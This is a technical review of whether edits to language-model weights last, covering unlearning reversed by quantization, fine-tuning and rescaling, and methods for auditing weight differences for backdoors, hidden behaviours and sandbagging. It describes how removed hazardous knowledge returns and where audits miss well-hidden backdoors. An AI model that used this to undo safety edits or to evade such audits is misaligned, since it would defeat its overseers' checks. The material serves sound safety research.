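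The curvature of the loss may explain the rest. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats rounding as a second weight change and expands the loss around the unlearned model to second order. It finds that the loss on the forgotten articles changes much more sharply around that point than the loss on the text the model should retain, so a small change to the weights can undo the forgetting.

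Wang and colleagues report that unlearned models kept 13 per cent of the original model's knowledge of the news articles at full precision and 54 per cent when rounded to 4 bits. These figures match the average scores for reproducing the articles word for word. The 54 per cent figure understates the recovery, because rounding also makes the original model worse at reproducing the articles. Compared with the rounded original, the rounded unlearned models kept about 92 per cent.

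Their remedy adds rounding noise to the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Applied to the method in the table, it lowered the 4-bit score on the articles from 50.1 to 28.3. The score on text to keep also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8, while a model that never saw the articles scores 46.5 after the same rounding. Both of the remedy's scores are close to the ordinary method's at full precision, so the remedy seems to preserve the whole edit, including the damage to performance on text to keep.

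### Is this true of every method?

The results depend on how the engineer makes and stores the edit. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using LoRA adapters. Four of the methods made the model forget a set of facts about fictitious authors, with accuracy between 0.8 and 3.7 per cent. Simulated 4-bit rounding raised this to between 5 and 26 per cent. But the effect did not appear when they merged the adapter into the model and rounded the combined weights to 4 bits. (Subtracting a task vector, which they also tried, left accuracy at 62 per cent even before rounding.)

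Khan and Sohel give poor evidence for their conclusion that 8-bit rounding is harmless. At 8 bits, accuracy on the facts to be forgotten was exactly zero for every method, including those that had forgotten almost nothing at full precision, so the simulated rounding probably broke the models or the measurement. Their own method kept accuracy on these facts near 4 per cent at both full precision and 4 bits, but the model had forgotten nearly everything, as its accuracy on the facts to keep fell to 4.5 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for ordinary gradient ascent.

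Strong forgetting, useful general ability and resistance to rounding may be incompatible, but some results are more encouraging. Models unlearned with the method in *KUDA* (2026) showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding reduced their general ability somewhat. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to 4 bits raised one of four forgetting scores (lower is better) by 9 points, but all four stayed well below the original model's scores at the same precision. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still found that 4-bit models generally retained more of what they were meant to forget than 8-bit ones. These differences are a reason to test an unlearned model at the precision people will use.

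### Relearning without the forgotten examples

Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge after further fine-tuning. Using it to test unlearning requires a control, because fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew. The best control is a model that was never trained on the unwanted data. If the unlearned model regains the knowledge much faster than the control learns it, unlearning had not removed all of it.

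Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with small image classifiers, which they could retrain from scratch without the unwanted images. Language models are less suitable because it is hard to say which documents taught a model a given skill. For the images to remove, the study used unusual ones, such as odd-looking aeroplanes, because a network classifies typical images correctly whether or not it has trained on them.

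After unlearning, accuracy on the unwanted images was about 50 per cent, close to that of the retrained network. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned networks on only the images they were supposed to remember. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the unwanted images rose to nearly 100 per cent. The retrained network's accuracy stayed near 50 per cent.

This looks like a large interaction. Plain fine-tuning on the retained images did not make the original network forget the unwanted ones, so under additivity, the same training should leave the unlearned network at about 50 per cent. The mechanism also seems to differ from rounding, because when Siddiqui and colleagues quantized these networks, the networks did not recover the forgotten images at any precision where they still worked.

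Two properties of the weights were tested as predictors of which edits last. One was the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and unlearned weights, and the other was whether accuracy drops along the straight path between them. Distance was the more reliable predictor. Unlearning was easy to reverse when the method had barely moved the weights, and more durable when it had moved them further.

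Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training on the retained images. Another directly rewards distance from the original. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most durable methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) similarly mixes the trained weights with random ones repeatedly.

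### Which weights moved?

Distance from the original weights can't be enough to make a removal last, because it is easy to move weights a long way without removing any capability. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B until its weights were 404 units from the original. This lowered its accuracy on questions about cyberattacks only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent. Further training did not raise the accuracy, so by that measure the edit looked durable, but there was almost nothing to recover.

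Their alternative measures whether an edit changed weights that matter more for the unwanted text than for the text to keep. For a weight Wᵢⱼ, let xⱼᶠ and xⱼʳ be the typical size of its input on the unwanted text and on the retained text. They define

Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| xⱼᶠ/xⱼʳ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| xⱼʳ/xⱼᶠ,

with a tiny constant in each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The alignment score is the cosine similarity between F and the squared weight changes, minus the cosine similarity between R and the same squared changes. Random noise raises both terms about equally, so its score is low.

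In a linear layer, the gradient for Wᵢⱼ is the error signal at output i multiplied by the input xⱼ. If xⱼ is zero on all the retained text, training on that text does not change Wᵢⱼ, and an edit to that weight survives. In practice, few inputs are always zero, so weights with near-zero inputs change slowly instead of staying fixed. This argument is first-order and weakens as training continues, because changes in earlier layers can alter xⱼ. It weakens further if the new training data includes the forgotten material, which activates those inputs.

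Chen and colleagues also turned the idea into an unlearning method, forget-retain pruning, which zeroes the weights that matter most for the unwanted text relative to the text to keep. They compared 30 unlearned models made with five methods. The alignment score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned after further training, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made by forget-retain pruning, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score did well even though the further training included the forgotten material, which is the case where the reasoning behind the score is weakest.

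Chen and colleagues' list of individual models supports a more modest conclusion. Without the models made by forget-retain pruning, the listed figures reproduce the published distance correlations for both model sizes. But the listed alignment scores give a correlation no stronger than about −0.4, however one breaks ties from rounding. Chen and colleagues may have used a different version of the score for the published correlation. Among the 18 models made by fine-tuning instead of pruning, the listed scores barely correlate with recovery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score is much better at separating selective edits from diffuse ones than at ranking diffuse edits.

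Chen and colleagues measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that someone must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. One method they tested, RMU, disrupts a model's internal states on unwanted text. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU lowered extraction strength to 0.105, but further training raised it to 0.742. The same training raised the score of a model that had never been trained on that text from 0.064 to 0.071. Nearly all of the RMU model's recovery therefore came from knowledge it still had.

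Forget-retain pruning had a more lasting effect than RMU but reduced general knowledge more. In Qwen2.5-14B, pruning lowered accuracy on the cyberattack questions from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent, and further training on retained text left it at 41.7. The same training raised the RMU model's accuracy from 47.9 to 55.2 per cent. But pruning also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent, compared with 78.2 for RMU. Guessing would get 25 per cent of the cyberattack questions right, so the pruned model still kept about half of its above-chance accuracy on them.

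No method kept the capability removed indefinitely. Extraction strength in a smaller model reached 0.999 with RMU and 0.752 with forget-retain pruning after ten times as much further training, compared with 0.365 for the model that had never seen the data.

### Why removing information is not a guarantee

A predictor can fail on the next model, so developers who release weights would like a guarantee. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing all information about an unwanted task from a model does not guarantee that an attacker will need a lot of training to teach it that task.

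They define recovery time as the number of training updates needed to reduce the model's expected loss on the unwanted task to a chosen threshold. A certificate is a lower bound on recovery time, calculated from some property of the released model, that holds for every model and attack in a stated class. As this property, they study mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They consider the mutual information between the model's weights and harmful training data, and between its internal representation and the right answers.

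The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function but learn at different speeds. Take a network whose output is a × b × x, where x is either +1 or −1 and the right answer is x itself. If a is 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of b, so it contains no information about the answer. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a learning rate of 1, changes a to b, so the output becomes b²x. The network is now perfect if b is 1, but its output is only 1 per cent of the right answer if b is 0.1, and it will never learn if b is 0.

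All three networks have zero information about the answer, so a certificate based on information alone must give them the same bound. That bound must hold for the network that recovers the capability fastest, so it can't exceed one update. The interaction between a and b also makes permanence hard to judge, because the effect of a later change to a depends entirely on b, and b has no effect on the output while a is zero.

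In large models too, rescaling some of a transformer's attention weights in opposite directions leaves its outputs unchanged. Rosati and colleagues found that after such a rescaling, a small language model that had unlearned a task recovered it in 25 updates instead of 280. The distance the weights have moved is also poor evidence of removal, because rescaling can move them a long way without changing any output.

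They then compared two public models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of which had trained on text filtered to exclude hazardous biology. After the same amount of further training on biology questions, the accuracies were:

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, then rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no protection once rescaling is taken into account, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. The rescaled filtered model still did 6 points worse on new questions than the unfiltered model in its original form, though with only three runs of each the difference is uncertain. By their own argument, a fair test would instead compare the fastest version of each model.

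The theorem shows only that information cannot serve as a certificate on its own. Filtering and unlearning may still slow an attacker down. Selective gradient masking, for example, was much slower to undo than a standard unlearning method. This is evidence about the kind of retraining Shilov and colleagues tried, but it doesn't set a lower bound on what a different attacker would need.

### What prompting misses

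Without a certificate, developers have to rely on tests, and most of these only vary the prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with tests that alter the model itself. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, producing 65 models at different stages of unlearning. They then applied five tests that search for revealing prompts and six that change weights or internal activations.

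The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology for the best model from four of the methods. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Best prompting test | Best test that alters the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
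| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A brief round of fine-tuning restores almost all of the capability that representation rerouting removes. The removal seems nearly perfect when tested with prompts alone, since accuracy is close to guessing and the best prompting test adds just 2 points. Tamper attack resistance is the only method in the table that withstood fine-tuning, but the model could barely write fluently, scoring 0.12 on a test of written answers compared with 0.78 for the original model.

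Che and colleagues did not include a control model that had never learned the biology, so some of the increase could be new learning. New learning probably explains little of the increase, because the fine-tuning was very short and used at most 128 examples.

Tests that alter the model are useful even if its weights will stay private, because nobody can try every prompt. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompting test. Combining results from tests that alter the model with prompting results also improved predictions of a model's worst response to prompts, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

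The pattern is strong but has exceptions. When the UK AI Security Institute tried a private prompting method that the rest of the team had not seen, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge in 60 of the 65 models. In the other five, a prompt recovered more, so a prompt that evaluators never tried could still recover knowledge from a model that passes a fine-tuning test. All 65 models also came from the same base model, and others may behave differently.

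## What can an auditor conclude from a difference between two sets of weights?

An auditor often has versions of a model from before and after a change and wants to know what the change did. For example, a company might download a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model without seeing the training data. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the exact weight change, but a list of billions of numbers doesn't show what the model now does differently. Testing both models reveals only behaviour that the auditor thinks to test for. It can miss a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the prompt, because whoever plants one will choose a trigger that nobody would guess.

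### Comparing the change with a known direction

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, build a direction in weight space for a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They give a model instructions to show the trait and collect its answers to simple questions. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on those answers without the instructions, so the trait has to come from the weights. They fine-tune a second copy on answers that show the opposite trait. If the two weight changes are τ₊ and τ₋, the trait vector is

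w = τ₊ − τ₋.

Subtracting one set of weights from the other should cancel whatever the model learned in both runs, such as the answer format. Adding a multiple of the difference w to the model's weights strengthens the trait. Fierro and Roger call this method contrastive weight steering. In their tests, it changed the content of sycophantic answers more than activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state instead of its weights.

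One way to audit a training run is to measure the cosine similarity between its weight change and a vector for "evil" behaviour. With a few exceptions, this identified the runs that had used data that causes emergent misalignment, without anyone having to find a misaligned answer.

Fierro and Roger's intuition is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network responds almost linearly. This was not true of CLIP, and even if a network responded exactly linearly, cosine similarity would not measure behaviour. For example, if an output has gradient (1, 1) with respect to two weights, the weight changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both raise it by 1, but their cosine similarity is zero.

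A low cosine similarity between a weight change and a harmful direction is weak evidence that the change is harmless. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares the direction that raises a measure of misalignment fastest at the original weights with three weight changes that had made a model broadly misaligned. The similarities were only 0.003 to 0.004, lower than for the first step of training on harmless chat, so an auditor who relied on this test would have found the harmless step more suspicious.

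Comparing the change with other complete training runs works better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned copies of four models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary useful tasks. They averaged the weight changes from the harmful runs (μ_C) and from the other two kinds (μ_N), and fitted each unknown change as

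γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N,

with neither coefficient below zero. The score is γ_C/(γ_C + γ_N). It had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the share of harmful examples in the training data. It also distinguished models trained to comply from models trained to refuse the very same prompts, with an AUROC of 0.988. (AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random harmful model above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

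The score failed on a kind of harm missing from the reference runs. For models with a backdoor that produces toxic text, the AUROC was 0.232, far worse than guessing. Adding backdoored models to the reference runs raised it to 0.721. A low score therefore means only that the weight change does not resemble the harmful training in the reference runs.

No fixed level of similarity counts as safe, because even a tiny similarity can be informative if the auditor has comparable runs to judge it against. In three of the four models, the harmful direction from LoRA training was almost perpendicular to the one from full fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.006. Scores built from LoRA references still ranked the fully fine-tuned models well.

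High similarity is also hard to interpret, because a vector that produces a trait may have other effects. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, used contrastive weight steering to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse requests for help with crimes. Refusals rose from 42.2 to 86.0 per cent on harmful prompts, but also from 1.2 to 15.4 per cent on harmless ones. When they confined the edit to the weights most involved in refusal, the model refused 83.6 per cent of harmful prompts and only 2.6 per cent of harmless ones. On hate-speech prompts, the model refused about equally few harmless requests with either method.

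### Reading the largest directions

The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) needs no reference runs. It applies singular value decomposition to the change in two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. It then runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the range of cosine similarities between the model's internal states and each direction. The monitor flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it. With t directions and n conversations, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n.

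In eight of nine backdoor experiments, the monitor flagged at least 93 per cent of responses to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms below 1 per cent. In the ninth, it flagged 67 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations, and the result improved when they chose different words. For three models that had each unlearned a topic, the monitor flagged 91, 36 and 95 per cent of responses about that topic. Steering along the same directions also recovered 77 per cent of one unlearned model's original performance on hazardous biology questions.

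Within a single layer, the effect of a weight difference ΔW is exactly linear, because it changes the output for an input a by ΔW·a. The method assumes that the largest changes to a layer's output are the ones that matter for behaviour, and that each direction can be interpreted separately. But later layers may amplify a small change and dampen a large one.

Singular value decomposition also produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the behaviours are perpendicular. Suppose fine-tuning adds two behaviours, u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, where all four vectors have length 1 and u₁·u₂ = v₁·v₂ = 0.5. The strongest output direction is then u₁ + u₂, with a singular value of 1.5, and the other is u₁ − u₂, with a singular value of 0.5. Neither direction matches a single behaviour, and an auditor who looked only at the strongest would see a blend of the two.

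Zhong and Raghunathan also tried open-ended auditing. They ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model label each direction from the conversations that activated it most and least. Qwen had 26 directions labelled as emoji-related, Llama had two and OLMo had one. Qwen used emojis in 50 per cent of suitable replies, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent, so the number of directions is a poor measure of how strong a behaviour is. None of OLMo's directions was labelled as political, although political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of the training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled. They suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour, but it may instead have caused a change that lay outside the top directions.

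This kind of audit cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. A monitor that keeps running after deployment can still catch the trigger the first time someone uses it.

Whether a behaviour shows up in the largest directions seems to depend on how the model learned it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that keeping only the largest direction of the change in each matrix made these behaviours much easier to find in models trained on synthetic documents, but helped little in models trained on example conversations. An auditor usually won't know which kind of training a model had.

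Other uses of these directions have been less successful. Bao and colleagues adapted them to distinguish models trained to comply from models trained to refuse, and got an AUROC of only 0.57, though Zhong and Raghunathan designed the method to monitor inputs, not to classify models. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of each weight change. It found most hidden rules of one kind, called redirects, but missed most other kinds.

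### When two directions work together

A behaviour may need two directions at once. If a logit is the product of two weights, and fine-tuning raises both from 0 to 1, adding either direction alone to the original model leaves the logit at 0, even at ten times the size of the fine-tuning change. Testing every pair of 1,280 directions would take 818,560 tests, and some behaviours may need three directions at once.

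Removing directions from the changed model is a useful second test. In this example, removing either one returns the logit to 0, so the test detects both. But removal misses redundant directions. If the logit is the larger of a and b, removing either one changes nothing, while adding either one to the original model has the full effect. An auditor should run both tests because each catches cases the other misses. Neither test detects a behaviour that the test prompts never bring out.

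### Exaggerating the change

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make rare behaviour common enough to notice. At each token, the auditor runs the models from before and after training and samples from

amplified logits = after + α(after − before).

This multiplies each token's probability by (p_after/p_before)^α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At α = 20, a token that training made 10 per cent more likely has its probability multiplied by a further 6.7 before rescaling.

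| Behaviour | α | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a question about marriage, after fine-tuning on data with 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Complying with a harmful request, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored model's secret phrase on ordinary prompts | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

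The second row is the most impressive result because the rest of the training run confirmed it. The finished model complied 1 time in 100 under normal sampling. Amplification had revealed the problem earlier in training, though the rate it produced was four times as high.

The method extrapolates logits, not weights. Both extrapolations would give the same result if the network were linear in its weights, but in general they differ. If the output is w² and training moves w from 0 to 1, setting α to 1 gives an output of 2, while doubling the weight change gives 4. Neither figure describes the trained model itself, whose output is 1.

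A behaviour that appears under amplification may be very rare in the unamplified model. Suppose a harmful token starts 8 logits behind the only alternative, and training brings it to 7.8 behind. Its probability rises from 0.034 to 0.041 per cent, a change few people would worry about. Amplification at α = 20 brings it to 3.8 logits behind and raises its probability to 2.2 per cent. Amplifying a harmless fine-tuning run in the same way would show how often such false alarms occur.

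Goodfire warns that the method is for detecting behaviour, not for measuring how common it is. When amplification produces a harmful answer, the auditor can feed that answer to the unamplified model and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. This gives the exact probability of that wording, and therefore a minimum for the probability of the behaviour.

Some behaviours found this way do occur naturally. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) presents a related method that steers a model through its logits without making its answers less probable than those from the ordinary audit. The method elicited more unwanted behaviour than the ordinary audit in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The ordinary audit eventually reached the same level, but needed many more samples.

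Finding nothing is harder to interpret. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) points out that the text may become incoherent before α is large enough for a rare token to appear. Instead of sampling, its method runs both models on ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often. In models with implanted biases, the list included tokens related to about a third of the biases.

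Both methods could miss a well-hidden backdoor. Amplification worked on Goodfire's backdoored models partly because they occasionally produced the secret phrase without the trigger. If a backdoor leaves the logits unchanged on every prompt without the trigger, amplification has no effect on those prompts.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned. They first made 4,760 small weight changes to the same base model. Each one taught the model to mention a particular topic, such as basketball, but only after a secret code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these changes so that a model with both the change and the adapter would name the topic when asked. They kept the other 100 for testing.

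A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. In Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code, a kind of trigger not included in its training data.

This method probably works because additivity fails. If the adapter's effect on the logits added to the weight change's effect, it would be the same for every fine-tuned model. The adapter could then bring out a topic that a model already slightly favoured when asked about its training, but it could not turn the model's behaviour on other prompts into an answer to that question. Applying the four-model interaction formula to the base model, the weight change and the adapter would show how much of the answer comes from interaction.

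A correct description can still leave out what the auditor most needs to know. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret trigger code instead of the topic, and the adapters failed on all 100 test changes in each of five models. The researchers suggest that a model can report a behaviour by partly performing it, but would have to run its trigger detector backwards to report a trigger. Adapters also worked only on the kind of change they had been trained on. On models trained on news stories, an adapter trained for hidden topics scored 1.25, while one trained for news scored 4.22.

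Larger models and more varied training have since improved the method. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.3-70B on hundreds of models with different implanted behaviours. An AI agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59 per cent of its AuditBench investigations, compared with 53 per cent using the next-best tool. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so up to nine could be wrong.

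Two of their other tests show how to read the adapter's reports:

- One model had learned 52 related habits, all of which served the hidden goal of pleasing the system that scored its answers. The adapter got it to admit to 16 of the habits, but never to the goal.
- Two models were deliberately underperforming on certain tests. With the adapter, they reported doing something like this in 33.0 per cent of answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for models that weren't. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is underperforming, one such report raises it to only about 19 per cent.

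Accidental side effects are even harder to describe. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public fine-tuned models and measured whether each had become safer or riskier than its base in 13 categories of harm. On new models and new categories, an ordinary adapter averaged 35.3 across accuracy and related scores, barely better than the 33.7 for always giving the most common answer. Their own adapter, which receives each layer's original output and the fine-tuning's contribution to it as separate inputs, averaged 41.3. When they gave it the sum instead, one of its scores for Qwen3-14B fell from 32.5 to 17.5, perhaps because the sum does not show which part is new.

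### What would verify an edit?

An engineer checking their own edit has an easier job than an outside auditor, because the engineer knows what the edit should do. But finding the edit intact in the weights does not show that it still works. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five models to remove or weaken their ability to write to the internal direction associated with refusal. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90 to 6 per cent. After ordinary fine-tuning on data in which only about 0.1 per cent of the examples were refusals, it rose to 61 per cent. Yet the fine-tuning had reversed less than 1 per cent of the edit in every model, so refusal had returned through a different mechanism. An edit that suppresses something harmful could fail in the same way.

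Verification therefore has to test behaviour, and under more than one condition:

| Condition to vary | What to compare | Problem this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Other changes | The base, the edit alone, a later change alone, and both | The later change cancels the edit |
| Prompt format | Raw text and each template that users will use | The edit works in only one format |
| Strength | The edit at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times its size | A slightly weaker edit would fail |
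| Matched control | A similar edit without the intended target | The effect comes from general damage |

The model should be tested after rounding its weights to the precision people will use, after a short round of fine-tuning, and after any merge the engineer expects, since abilities removed by unlearning often return after such changes. Each test should measure the target behaviour, closely related abilities and broader side effects separately, because a narrow harm can remain after the broad one is gone.

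Only testing the edit at full strength shows what the released model will do, but testing it at other strengths shows how much its strength can change before it stops working. An edit that removes an ability at full strength but does nothing at half strength is risky to release, because averaging the model's weights with another model's may halve the edit.

Random noise of the same length is a poor control because random changes interact very little with anything. A better control repeats the same training with only the target changed, as Bao and colleagues did when they replaced compliance with refusal on identical prompts. Matched controls let an auditor distinguish behaviour that fine-tuning revealed from behaviour it taught, as in tests of relearning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes 3 to 25 per cent of a model's parameters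 on a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more in models that already have it than in controls that differ only in lacking it. The gap closes if the auditor fine-tunes too many parameters.

With one later change and two prompt formats, the full set of combinations requires 18 models and 36 test runs for each behaviour. That is practical for common behaviours, but rare ones need far more samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 samples will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 samples with no harmful answers, and the result applies only to the kinds of prompt tested.
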